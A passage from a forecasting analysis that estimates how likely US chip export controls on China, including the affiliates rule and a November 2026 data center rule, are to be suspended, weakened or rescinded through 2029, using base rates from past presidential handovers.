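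The AI Diffusion Rule alone accounts for the increase from 9 to 18 percent. Because BIS deleted most of the rule in November 2026, the two definitions produce the same result.

Counting suspended rules does not change the result for inherited chip rules, because no president has suspended one. It does change the result for the full set of thirteen, which includes measures that presidents issued and later reversed themselves. Three of the thirteen are gone, which gives 4/15, or 27 percent. Adding the suspended affiliates rule raises this to 33 percent, and adding the two loosened measures raises it to 47 percent.

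The 18 percent estimate for inherited controls is very uncertain. Even if the nine measures were independent, its 90 percent range would run from about 4 to 39 percent. They aren't independent, because one administration decided whether to keep six of them. Presidents removed an inherited chip control after one of the two handovers, so counting each handover as a single event puts the chance of at least one removal after the next at (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. Treating the nine measures as independent, with an 18 percent risk each, puts it at about 84 percent. The true chance is probably between these two figures.

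The 2025 handover was also unusual because it brought back the president who had begun the policy. Trump's decision to leave Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List in 2025 is weak evidence of how a president who hadn't listed them would treat them, so the estimate doesn't count those listings a second time.

The estimate also depends on how one divides the rules. Treating the 2022 rule as one measure reduces the number of measures to eight and gives an estimate of 20 percent. Splitting the AI Diffusion Rule into its worldwide license requirement, its control on model weights and its extension of the foreign direct product rule gives two removals among eleven measures and an estimate of 23 percent.

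Officials may avoid issuing controls that they expect a successor, an ally or Beijing to overturn. If so, those controls never enter the record, which makes chip controls in general look more durable than they are, and recounting the published ones can't correct for this. The pause in Entity List additions during the trade truce may have kept many such controls out of the record. The 18 percent figure therefore applies only to controls that an administration cared enough about to publish.

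### The affiliates rule after January 10, 2027

BIS suspended the affiliates rule only six weeks after it took effect. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) describes the suspension as an exchange for Chinese concessions. The rule will return automatically after January 10 unless BIS acts.

Almost every factor favors another delay. The rule has been part of a trade bargain from the start, and China's matching suspension ends at about the same time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were friendly when they met on November 19, though disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Letting the rule return would put Chinese companies' subsidiaries under new restrictions during those talks.

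The administration could still bring the rule back under pressure from the Nvidia scandal and a more hostile Congress. BIS could also issue a weaker version. Two lawyers writing for Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, predicted after the first suspension that the rule would return only for firms owned by companies on the Entity List. The original also covers firms owned by listed military end users and by some people under Treasury sanctions. The narrower version would spare exporters some work but still reach the subsidiaries of Huawei and SMIC.

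A reasonable forecast for the end of January 2027 is an 80 percent chance that the rule will still be suspended, a 10 percent chance that it will be in force as written, and a 10 percent chance of another outcome, such as a narrower version or repeal. The suspension has come up for renewal only once, so this forecast is based mainly on the state of the talks.

### The November 2026 data center rule

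The data center rule is harder to predict because the factors conflict. It targets Chinese users, but it also requires licenses for ordinary buyers in five countries not under arms embargoes. Companies have already begun to comply, and American cloud companies have an exemption worth defending. But Trump issued the rule, and he has weakened four of the seven chip measures he imposed earlier. Applying Laplace's formula to that record gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 56 percent, that the rule will be weakened in some way.

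Beijing has already made the rule a bargaining issue. A day after its release, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The timing makes a bargain convenient, because public comments on the data center rule close on January 19, between the dates when the affiliates rule and China's metals ban are due to return, and the first license deadline for data centers follows in February.

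The comments could also lead to changes even if China does nothing. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals are contestable, and suggests that companies comment on how BIS sets the computing threshold and adds sites together. An operator that believed its Chinese contracts were legal has a strong reason to object.

Congress makes outright repeal less likely. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The remote access provision in the annual defense bill would have a similar effect if it became law.

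There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that BIS will have rescinded or suspended the data center control by November 2027, and about a 50 percent chance that it will have weakened it, for example by raising the threshold, delaying the deadline or granting licenses generously. The country license requirements look more vulnerable than the data center control. A government such as Malaysia's could offer its own checks on diversion in return for an exemption, and Washington could agree without appearing to give China anything. There is about a 35 percent chance that at least one of the five countries will no longer be subject to the requirement by then.

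### Chip controls at the January 2029 handover

The next president will inherit controls that mostly target China, and such controls have the best survival record. Excluding the AI Diffusion Rule, eight chip measures have reached a handover, and presidents rescinded or stopped enforcing none of them. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives each inherited control a 10 percent risk of being rescinded or no longer enforced.

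For the oldest of these, including the Huawei and SMIC listings and the equipment limits, the risk of repeal during the new president's first year is probably closer to 5 percent. They have survived presidents of both parties, and removing them would attract attention in Congress without solving an obvious problem for a new administration. The chance that the new president drops at least one chip control in that year is much higher, perhaps 40 percent. The most likely candidates are whatever restrictions Trump issues in his last months and the licenses for friendly countries.

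The review policy for chips like the H200 is more likely to change than the text of any major rule, and it could be tightened or loosened. According to a Brookings essay, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called Trump's December 2025 approval of H200 sales "nuts". A Democratic president who hired former Biden officials would probably restore the presumption of denial. The essay defended looser sales on the grounds that superintelligence was not imminent and AI progress had leveled off. Rapid progress since then has weakened that argument, and a Republican president might find it hard to use in 2029. If the current policy is still in place at the handover, there is about an even chance that the next president will tighten it within a year, and about a 15 percent chance of further loosening.

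A large advance in Chinese chipmaking would change these numbers more than the election would. If Huawei could supply all the AI chips that Chinese companies wanted, a president of either party might raise the threshold.

Few published forecasts are comparable to these. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted that pressure from both parties to reverse Trump's looser policy would grow during 2026, and it did. The council also warned that the approved exports could add two to three years' growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone, which has not happened, largely because Beijing kept most of the chips out. In mid-2025 the Takshashila Institution thought that continuity between Trump and Biden made a major reversal difficult, but Trump announced the H200 sales five months later.

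Forecasting platforms have mostly asked about new controls instead of the survival of old ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* asked about new controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. The consensus forecast fell from 55 percent in May to 10 percent with three weeks of the year left. An older question on the platform, *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020), drew 88 forecasters around the 2021 handover, but it asked how many companies would face new restrictions. Lawrence (2023), in *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported*, came closer to asking about survival, with a question on whether restricted chips would go to China before 2024, 2026 or 2032. Only 15 people made forecasts, and the forecasting site Metaculus annulled the question in March 2025, more than a year before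 the first licensed H200s arrived.
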